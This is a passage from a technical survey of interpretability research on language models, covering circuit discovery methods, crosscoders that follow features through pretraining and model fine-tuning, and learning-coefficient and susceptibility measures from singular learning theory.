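*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the original EAP method did better than ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time and checks each removal by real patching, though not because EAP's estimates were especially accurate. EAP scores each edge separately, so the top edges may not work together as a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a copying task in Pythia models with 160 million parameters or more. Circuits from EAP-IG kept only 2 to 15% of the models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79 to 99%. If two models' circuits differ, the search method may therefore be part of the reason.

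### When shared components say little about a task

The opposite error is to take overlap as proof of a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to extract a separate circuit for each prompt, consisting of the top 10% of heads and MLP layers. They then collected the components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts. In the median case, this common set covered 88.6% of a prompt's circuit. That suggests a stable mechanism, but their comparisons between tasks showed that much of the set is not specific to the task.

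In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP layers and three heads. One head was an attention sink, and the other two attended to the relevant tokens whatever the task. Components that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits were not much more specific to that task, except for addition. Removing the components specific to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

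The pattern reversed for individual neurons. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's, but the common set covered only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder units behaved much like neurons. The choice of unit therefore largely determines whether a circuit looks stable or specific.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuits for the indirect-object task and a task about the colours of objects. Li and Subramani cite its finding that, in GPT-2 Medium, the first circuit shares 78% of its heads with the second. They point out that such overlap could mean that the tasks share an algorithm, or only that every task needs those heads. The same ambiguity arises when two model families appear to share a circuit, so researchers also need to measure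 the overlap for unrelated tasks.

Another method compares how tasks relate to each other within each model. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that tasks fell into nearly the same families in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, including number comparison, subject–verb agreement and factual recall. But ablating nine heads that appeared to support many tasks in Pythia had no more effect than ablating random heads. The two models may organise tasks similarly, but the comparison did not identify heads that Pythia relies on.

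*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models for code, also argues against treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. Ranking languages by how much circuitry they share gives the same order in each model it compares, but the amount shared differs between models.

### Different circuits that work equally well

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms by changing only how common the words in a prompt were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, after which the model must produce the target. The words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

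The circuits differed by word frequency. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands, and the circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. These results could suggest that the models process rare and common words separately.

Further tests did not support that. When the researchers added the edges unique to one band to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on other bands improved 81 to 97% as much as accuracy on the band the edges came from. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% of a full circuit's accuracy. These models' internal states were also interchangeable between bands. When the researchers replaced the state at the last position with one from a prompt in another band, the model produced the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time.

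Much of the variation came from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three repeats for the same band, yet a circuit from one repeat worked just as well on the data from another. When several routes carry the same information, small differences in the examples can change which ones ACDC keeps.

The usual way of testing circuits can hide this because it keeps every output of each selected component, including connections the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, testing the common edges this way raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Part of a circuit can therefore look nearly complete because information flows through connections outside it.

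Bayat Makou and colleagues studied one simple task in one model family. They also had no case of real specialisation with which to check that their tests would detect it. Such cases may exist, since *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another, and that for some pairs, each variant's circuit fails on the other variant's examples. Variants of an arithmetic task had no such pairs. Testing each circuit on the other variant's inputs is therefore more informative than counting shared edges. But two model families have no edges in common, so researchers cannot simply transfer a circuit from Qwen to Llama and run the same test.

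### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether even a single network has a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking for each of the two valid combinations separately.

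The researchers enumerated every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit.

Starting from candidate algorithms did not show which one the network used. Researchers took two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each. To count as a match, changing the neurons had to always affect the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

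The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused.

XOR has only four inputs, so it constrains an explanation much less than a language task would. But Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in language models needs to show why.

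If an explanation only has to predict a model's behaviour or help control it, several may serve equally well. If it is supposed to identify the algorithm the model actually runs, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Having several possible explanations makes comparing models risky, because two researchers could study the same network, describe different algorithms and wrongly conclude that they had found two mechanisms.

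### Comparing models without interpreting them first

Sun and Toneva propose a way around this problem. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes how the network computes the task. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. In practice the two sets of implementations match only approximately, so they measure the distance between the sets, which is the furthest that any network in either set lies from the nearest network in the other.

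No one can list every implementation, so their procedure samples some. To compare models 1 and 2, it takes these steps:

1. Find components of each model that do not affect the task, and change them to create variants. A variant should still run the same algorithm as its original.
2. Record the hidden representations of the models and variants on the same inputs. The distance between two networks is the error left after fitting the best linear map from each one's representations to the other's.
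3. Check whether model 1 is at least as close to one of its own variants as to model 2, then do the same for model 2. Repeat this over n rounds, and let s be the number of times the answer is yes.
4. Calculate the score, called congruity:

   congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each round has two comparisons, so ten rounds have 20. If a model is closer to its own variant in all 20, then s/n = 2 and congruity is 0. If this happens in only 11, then s/n = 1.1 and congruity is 0.9, because the other model is almost as likely to be the closer one. The method doesn't require identifying the algorithm.

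For the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva created ten variants of each GPT-2 and Pythia model and compared them on 200 sentences using congruity, the score that separated the hand-coded sorting programs from the counting ones. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier circuit studies, which had found somewhat different mechanisms in the two families. Pythia-160M also matched Pythia-2.8B, so Sun and Toneva argue that interpreting the smaller model is enough for this task.

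Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect representations to interpretations. In simplified form, if D is the distance between two models' representations and ε is the distance between their interpretations, then

(D − s₁)/(L + 1) ≤ ε ≤ D + s₂ + κ₁ + κ₂

The terms s₁ and s₂ allow for approximation errors and for differences in the models' outputs. L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change its representations. Each κ measures how far apart the implementations of one interpretation can be. The lower bound means that very different representations rule out equivalent interpretations if the other terms are small. The upper bound is weaker when an interpretation is vague, because very different networks can implement it. κ is then large, and similar representations guarantee little.

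The procedure needs only a list of components that do not matter, which is easier to get than a complete circuit. It could therefore be useful for models like Llama and Gemma, where Bhardia and colleagues could not isolate a complete circuit. But it still relies on patching to identify those components, and the choice of what to change determines how detailed the comparison is. Representations that differ in nonlinear ways may also need a different measure of distance.

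Models in one family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differed. The hand-coded programs partly address this problem, because their variants had different architectures and weights. The language-model results could still reflect either a shared algorithm or the shared data and tokenizer. A high score would show only that two models probably use the same algorithm, so someone would still have to work out what that algorithm is in one of them.

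## Following features through pretraining with crosscoders

An attention head keeps its place in the architecture throughout training, so researchers can follow it from one checkpoint to the next. A feature, however, is a direction in activation space, and that direction can change as the model learns. Someone who finds a feature for plural nouns in one checkpoint therefore doesn't know where to look for it in the next.

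### Why separate dictionaries do not match

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of feature directions, called a dictionary. It is hard to follow features by training an autoencoder on each checkpoint and pairing up the units, because their order is arbitrary and many have no match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. The autoencoders had 131,000 units each and shared only 30% of their features. So if the dictionaries of two checkpoints differ, the model may have changed, or the autoencoders may just have learned different features.

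The mismatch matters less than one might expect from the 30% figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict tokens. The other features have little individual effect and seem to be different ways of dividing up the same few dimensions. But a researcher who wants to find out when a particular feature formed still needs to know that it is the same feature at every checkpoint.

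One solution is to train a dictionary on the original model and then fine-tune it along with the model, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Another is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on all the checkpoints at once.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method mainly to follow features across the layers of one model. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, replaced the layers with checkpoints. Their procedure has four steps:

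1. Run the same text through every checkpoint θ and record the activation a^θ(x) at one layer for each token x.
2. Multiply each activation by that checkpoint's own encoder matrix and add up the results. This gives one list of feature strengths that all the checkpoints share:

   f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(x) + b_enc)

   where σ sets weak values to zero.
3. Reconstruct each checkpoint's activation from the shared list with that checkpoint's own decoder matrix:

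   â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ f(x) + b_dec^θ

4. Adjust all the matrices to minimise

   Σ_θ ‖a^θ(x) − â^θ(x)‖² + λ Σ_θ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) ‖W_dec,i^θ‖)

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which Ω grows with the size of each feature's contribution to the reconstruction at each checkpoint. That size is the feature's strength multiplied by its decoder norm, the length of its decoder vector at that checkpoint. If the penalty counted only strengths, training could reduce it by making every strength tiny and every decoder vector long.

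Suppose there are three checkpoints with two-dimensional activations, and the token is "keys". One feature detects this word and has strength 1. Another detects plural nouns and has strength 2. These strengths are the same at every checkpoint, but the features' decoder vectors differ. Ignoring the biases, the reconstructed activation at each checkpoint is the word feature's decoder vector plus twice the plural feature's decoder vector.

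| Checkpoint | Word vector | Plural vector | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |

Across the three checkpoints, the decoder norm of the word feature is 1, 0.5 and 0, so the feature fades. The norm of the plural feature is 0, 1 and 1, so the feature appears at the second checkpoint. Its decoder vector turns by about 37 degrees between the second and third checkpoints, but its norm stays the same.

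If these reconstructions are exact, giving the plural feature a vector of (0, 0.5) at checkpoint 1, where the model does not yet represent plurals, changes the reconstruction there to (1, 1). This adds 1 to the squared error and also raises the penalty. Training therefore pushes the norm of a feature's vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent.

Ge and colleagues tested this interpretation of the norms by training linear probes to predict, from each checkpoint's activations, when a feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norms, so a feature with a larger norm was usually easier to detect.

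### Most features start forming near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. On each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone.

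Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features were present in the random starting weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually decayed. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of training) and peaked at various later times. Some rose abruptly and others slowly.

Feature directions also shifted at step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to what they had been, and then turned only gradually. Most emergent features lasted, with norms above a threshold at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed then had to persist almost to the end to exceed 60%.

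The pattern recurred in two more seeds of Pythia-160M and in a GPT-2 model. It also recurred when the researchers used different text or only 16 checkpoints. It was different in the first two layers of Pythia-160M, where most features existed from the start.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

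Known types of feature in Pythia-6.9B arose in a clearer order. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a pair of tokens is about to repeat, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That is surprisingly late, because induction heads appear in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000.

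Ge and colleagues describe a fault in crosscoders that may explain the delay. In Pythia-160M, they found three features that respond to long repeated passages, each present during a separate period of training. From step 2,000 onwards, almost every checkpoint had exactly one of these features. The model had the concept throughout, but the crosscoder split it into successive features, and larger dictionaries split it into more. Such splitting was rare and mainly affected features that are active very often. Still, a crosscoder feature does not always appear when the model acquires the concept.

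### Statistical learning and feature learning

Training loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns simple statistics: how often each token occurs and how often each pair of tokens occurs in sequence. They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and each of these two distributions in real text. Both divergences quickly fell to low values, while the loss approached the minimum that a model could reach from such frequencies alone. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

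Their other evidence is how much room the features take up. The dimensionality of feature i at one checkpoint is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is its decoder vector and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and two equally strong features that point the same way have 1/2 each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, and in the largest crosscoder it ended at about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues infer that the initialisation features were squeezed together to make room for new ones.

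The evidence for the statistical phase comes partly from the model's outputs, which can lag behind its internal representations. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that the unembedding matrix is also still being trained. They fitted a crosscoder to the rows of this matrix instead of to activations, so they needed only the weights of each checkpoint. In Pythia, the matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, a window that includes step 1,000.

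At step 1,000 of training, Pythia-1B ranked "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues decoded the same final vector with the unembedding matrix from the end of training, "are" ranked higher. So a model may already represent more than simple word statistics while its predictions still look like them. In small models trained for the study, raising only the unembedding matrix's learning rate made the outputs catch up with the internal representations sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

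This weakens the claim that the model learns almost nothing but word statistics before features form, but it does not undermine the date at which they form, because Ge and colleagues measured features in a middle layer. The number of phases also depends on the measure. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found three phases in the geometry of OLMo and Pythia models' representations (*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*), and other researchers date stages from the shape of the loss. Ge and colleagues could not test for their two phases in OLMo or BLOOM, whose public checkpoints start too late.

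### Linking features to performance

A feature can exist without affecting what the model does. To find the features that matter for a task, Ge and colleagues used the same averaged-gradient estimate as EAP-IG, but scored crosscoder features instead of connections between components.

Crosscoders were used to trace the features behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M, in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first. Later features responded to the phrase between the noun and the verb, or to the end of that phrase, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different times in training. Removing a few tens of the 98,304 features disrupted performance on the task, and keeping only a few tens restored it.

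On the indirect-object task, removing the top features also hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features distinguishing the two names are only part of what the task requires. Like other patching methods, this one misses whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured how a feature's importance changes between checkpoints. They estimated the effect of removing the feature at each of three checkpoints and divided each effect by the sum of all three. In Pythia-1B, at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, while a feature for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Grammatical features generally replaced detectors for particular tokens, even after accuracy had stopped improving.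 In BLOOM, a multilingual model, languages written in the Latin script came to share more of their most important features, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

### From a feature to its circuit

These results don't show how a model computes a feature. Each crosscoder covers one layer, so it can show that a plural-noun feature is present there but not which heads and neurons produced it. The shared encoder doesn't show how any one model computes the feature either, because it combines activations from every checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues leave circuits to future work.

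A crosscoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the part it misses can affect the model's predictions. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss usually rose by less than 0.2, but it rose by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

A method can also reconstruct activations well without identifying which parts of them the model uses. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven models into components using four methods other than crosscoders. Selecting components for accurate reconstruction kept 73% of them in the median model, while selecting them to preserve the model's predictions kept only 6.6%. The smaller set lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, although its reconstruction barely resembled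 the original activations. Much of what a crosscoder learns to reconstruct may therefore have little effect on the model's next-token predictions.

In crosscoders that span layers, decoder norms can be misleading about which layers a feature depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers together and found that a typical feature's decoder norms were spread over nearly all of them. But when they removed layers from the input one at a time, they found that the feature's strength depended on only about two. They got more coherent features by making the layers share parameters and by hiding random layers during training. Crosscoders that span checkpoints have the same architecture, so a feature could have a large decoder norm at one checkpoint while its strength depends mainly on activations from others. The probe test by Ge and colleagues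 provides some reassurance because it detected features from each checkpoint's activations separately.

### Comparing two models

A crosscoder's sources can also be two different models. Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of the base model Anthropic had fine-tuned it from. Judged by decoder norms, between 4,000 and 5,000 of a million features were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. The shared features mostly pointed in the same direction in both models. Most of the exclusive ones were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to be polysemantic and active unusually often.

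Many exclusive features may not be exclusive at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which the usual penalty, which is proportional to each contribution, can create them:

- **Complete shrinkage.** The penalty removes a weak contribution entirely. If a feature really contributes c to an activation, the crosscoder chooses the y that minimises (c − y)² + λy, which is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 in the chat model shrinks to 2.5, but a contribution of 0.4 in the base model shrinks to 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model.
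- **Latent decoupling.** The crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. The penalty adds up the contributions in both models, so two separate features cost no more than one shared feature.

To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly exclusive feature and calculated the scale at which it best fits each model's activations. If the ratio of the two scales is near 0, the feature is exclusive, and if it is near 1, both models have it. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

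The remedy was BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features, keeping only the strongest in each batch of text. Weak contributions no longer shrink, and a concept split across two features counts twice toward the limit. With BatchTopK, most of the chat-only features were genuine, including several for refusing requests and one for false statements by the user.

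The crosscoders still missed much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct explained at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part they reconstructed.

Shrinkage could also affect when Ge and colleagues report that features appear. Their penalty levels off for strong contributions but still suppresses weak ones, so a feature's weak early contributions could be missing from its curve. The feature would then seem to appear later, or more suddenly, than it did.

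Other fixes address particular comparisons. *Delta-Crosscoder*, a 2026 study of models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, reports finding features that caused the changed behaviour in all ten of its test models. Models with different architectures are harder to compare. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one and found no clear division between shared and exclusive features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model in advance and fixes their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. This makes those features exclusive within the crosscoder, but the other model may still have the concept. Anthropic also warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, which someone then has to sort through.

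Minder and colleagues say that, even for a correctly identified chat-only feature, a crosscoder cannot show whether fine-tuning created the feature or the base model already had it and used it in different situations.

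## Detecting new structure from the shape of the loss

One way to detect new structure during training is to change a model's weights slightly and measure how much the loss rises. The rise indicates how much of the network the current solution uses. If that amount changes during training, something inside the model has probably changed too, even if nobody yet knows what. This method needs only the weights and the loss, whereas the progress measures for modular addition require a circuit that someone has already worked out, and a crosscoder requires training a large dictionary.

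The idea comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, doubling an attention head's value matrix and halving its output matrix doesn't change what the head computes, because only the product of the two matrices matters. Timaeus, a research organisation that applies the theory to AI alignment, produced much of the work on language models.

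### Complexity as the volume of low-loss weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure complexity by volume. Let w* be a trained network's weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too. Leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When ε is small, each halving of ε requires about λ more bits to specify the weights. A solution with a low λ is therefore simple, in that it takes little information to describe.

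Two losses that depend on a single weight show the difference.

| | Loss w² | Loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with loss below 0.01 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.32 to 0.32 |
| Weights with loss below 0.0001 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the first range tenfold but the second only about threefold. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. The loss (u + v)² has two weights but a λ of 1/2, because an increase in u can cancel a decrease in v. Steepness doesn't affect λ, so 100w² has the same λ as w². λ is therefore roughly half the number of directions that the data constrain, and directions in which the loss is very flat near the minimum count for less.

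### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from random samples:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

Here L_n(w) is the average loss on n training samples, and E is an average over weights w drawn from near w*. The probability of drawing w is proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the draws favour low loss, and its standard value is 1/ln n. The localisation strength γ controls how close the draws stay to w*.

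When γ is negligible, the formula gives the right answer for both one-weight losses. With w², the average loss of the draws is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. With w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at w* and repeats the step

w_new = w − (η/2)(nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)) + noise

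where η is the step size, ∇L_m(w) is the gradient of the loss on a batch of m samples, and the noise has variance η in each weight. The gradient moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise makes them explore. Averaging the losses along the way gives E.

### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. They treated plateaus in the λ curve as boundaries between stages and looked for what changed in each stage.

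| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, and λ fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

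The motivation for looking at plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics, where the favoured solution after n samples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's loss. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. The simpler one wins until n reaches about 20,000, and then the more accurate one takes over. This is only an analogy for ordinary training, and it doesn't explain why λ fell in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of such decreases an open problem.

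Other training runs produced similar stages. Composition scores also showed that the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect in LM2, before their attention patterns changed. But the curve alone showed only that something was happening. Hoogland and colleagues could identify the induction circuit because earlier work had provided tests for it. The match in timing does not establish that changes in λ and in the circuit have a common cause.

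They also found stages in a second small transformer, which learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. In this model, λ fell sharply late in training, while many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero and the output stopped depending on many other parameters. Statistics based on the loss's second derivatives did not show clear stage boundaries in this model.

### Restricting the weights and the data

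A single number for the whole model cannot show where a change happened. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same language model with two refinements:

- **Weight refinement** disturbs only one component, such as a head, and keeps all other weights fixed. The result measures how much information that component contains.
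- **Data refinement** measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as code, instead of the training data.

The two can be combined, for example to measure how much information one head contains about code. The formula stays the same, but the sampler updates only the chosen weights and computes the loss on the chosen text.

With the first refinement, the curves for the 16 heads began alike and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched a separate classification of the heads by what they did. In the second layer, the induction heads had low values, as expected of a simple algorithm. The heads with the highest values had memorised many multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may contain gaps.

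The second refinement separated heads that had looked the same. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues predicted that on code λ would rise for induction heads and fall for multigram heads, and it did. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (layer and head, counting from zero), had nearly identical λ on the training data, but λ was much higher for 1:6 on code. Ablation supported this difference, since removing 1:6 most harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, whereas removing 1:7 mattered more for natural language.

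### A circuit for multigrams

Wang and colleagues also found a circuit that nobody had described before. They suspected that heads in the two layers would start working together on complicated multigrams around LM3, displacing what the heads had learned about simple ones. To test this, they used text from a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams, as the data for the second refinement.

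From LM3 onwards, the first-layer multigram heads lost information about this text relative to the training data. This was surprising because ablation showed that they still mattered for predicting multigrams. One explanation was that they had begun passing information to second-layer heads.

The researchers tested this on head 1:5, which matches brackets. Path patching showed that for nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, the head came to depend on the first-layer multigram heads at about the predicted time. For a single pair of parentheses, the dependence was small by the end of training. Composition scores between the multigram heads of the two layers also rose together during LM4.

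This is the best example of the method leading to new structure, but it still needed a hypothesis. Although the whole-model curve can be used without any prior idea of what will form, the refinements require someone to choose a component and a kind of text, and here a specific guess guided the choice of text. The evidence for how the heads interact came from path patching and composition scores, because λ cannot show which heads communicate or what they compute.

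### Susceptibilities

Testing every kind of text this way would take a separate sampling run for each. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead calculate how a component would respond to a small shift in the training data. If q is the original data distribution and q′ is another, such as legal text, the shifted distribution is

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

For a component C, let φ be the rise in loss when only C's weights are disturbed. C's susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ. It equals a covariance under the original distribution:

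χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L and L′ are the losses on q and q′. The same draws therefore serve for any number of shifts, with no retraining.

The shift can be as small as one token in one context. Suppose three disturbances of a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on that token by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Subtracting the overall increases from the token's increases gives 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and χ is about −0.013. The disturbances that damage the model most also damage this prediction most, so the head probably helps to make it. Baker and colleagues call this pattern "expression" and the opposite case, in which harmful disturbances make the token more likely, "suppression". In practice, they compare each χ value with the head's average over many tokens before interpreting its sign.

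In the 3-million-parameter model, the pattern of susceptibilities separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. But the heads within a layer mostly responded alike. A single shared pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the differences between heads lie in the small remainder. Susceptibilities were also almost uncorrelated with the change in loss on the same tokens after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that susceptibilities do not measure how much a prediction depends on a head.

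*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the susceptibilities of many tokens in two dimensions and follows the maps through training. The same kinds of token ended up in the same parts of the map in all four seeds. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 510 interpretable clusters in Pythia-14M, about half of which matched features from sparse autoencoders. The other half may include structure that sparse autoencoders miss, but finding a cluster of responses does not by itself identify a circuit.

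A stronger test is to change the data and see whether the predicted structure changes. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities in reverse, to choose which training examples to give more weight. In a small language model, this made the induction circuit form sooner or later, depending on the direction of the reweighting. In a parenthesis-balancing task, it determined which of two algorithms the network learned.

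### Larger models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for whole Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true values for models this size, so they compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ were generally harder to compress. For quantisation, which stores weights with less precision, the relationship was linear over much of training. Because compression also disturbs the weights, this result supports the estimate as a measure of sensitivity more than as the exact exponent in the theory.

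*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) scales susceptibilities up to a Gemma 2 reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers and learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Such models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. The team calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on a benchmark, reweighted the pairs and trained the model again.

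Accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on questions where the worse answer was longer or more formatted, and fell from 88% to 74% when the better answer was. Overall accuracy barely changed. The same weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. But the researchers measured responses in benchmark losses, not in heads or neurons, so the results show which data produce the bias but not which circuit implements it.

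Outside language, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator of λ to reinforcement learning, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the later method to physical data.

### How sampler settings change the estimate

In theory, λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a mid-training checkpoint is probably not at one. The estimate also depends on β, γ and the step size. For a million samples, the standard β makes nβ about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues found that such large values require very small steps and long runs, so they replaced n with the batch size of 100, which makes nβ about 22.

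With nβ at 22 and γ at 100, close to their settings, the estimator gives 0.15 for the loss w² and 0.49 for 100w², although both should be 0.5. In practice, then, a direction counts fully only if the loss rises steeply compared with the pull towards w*.

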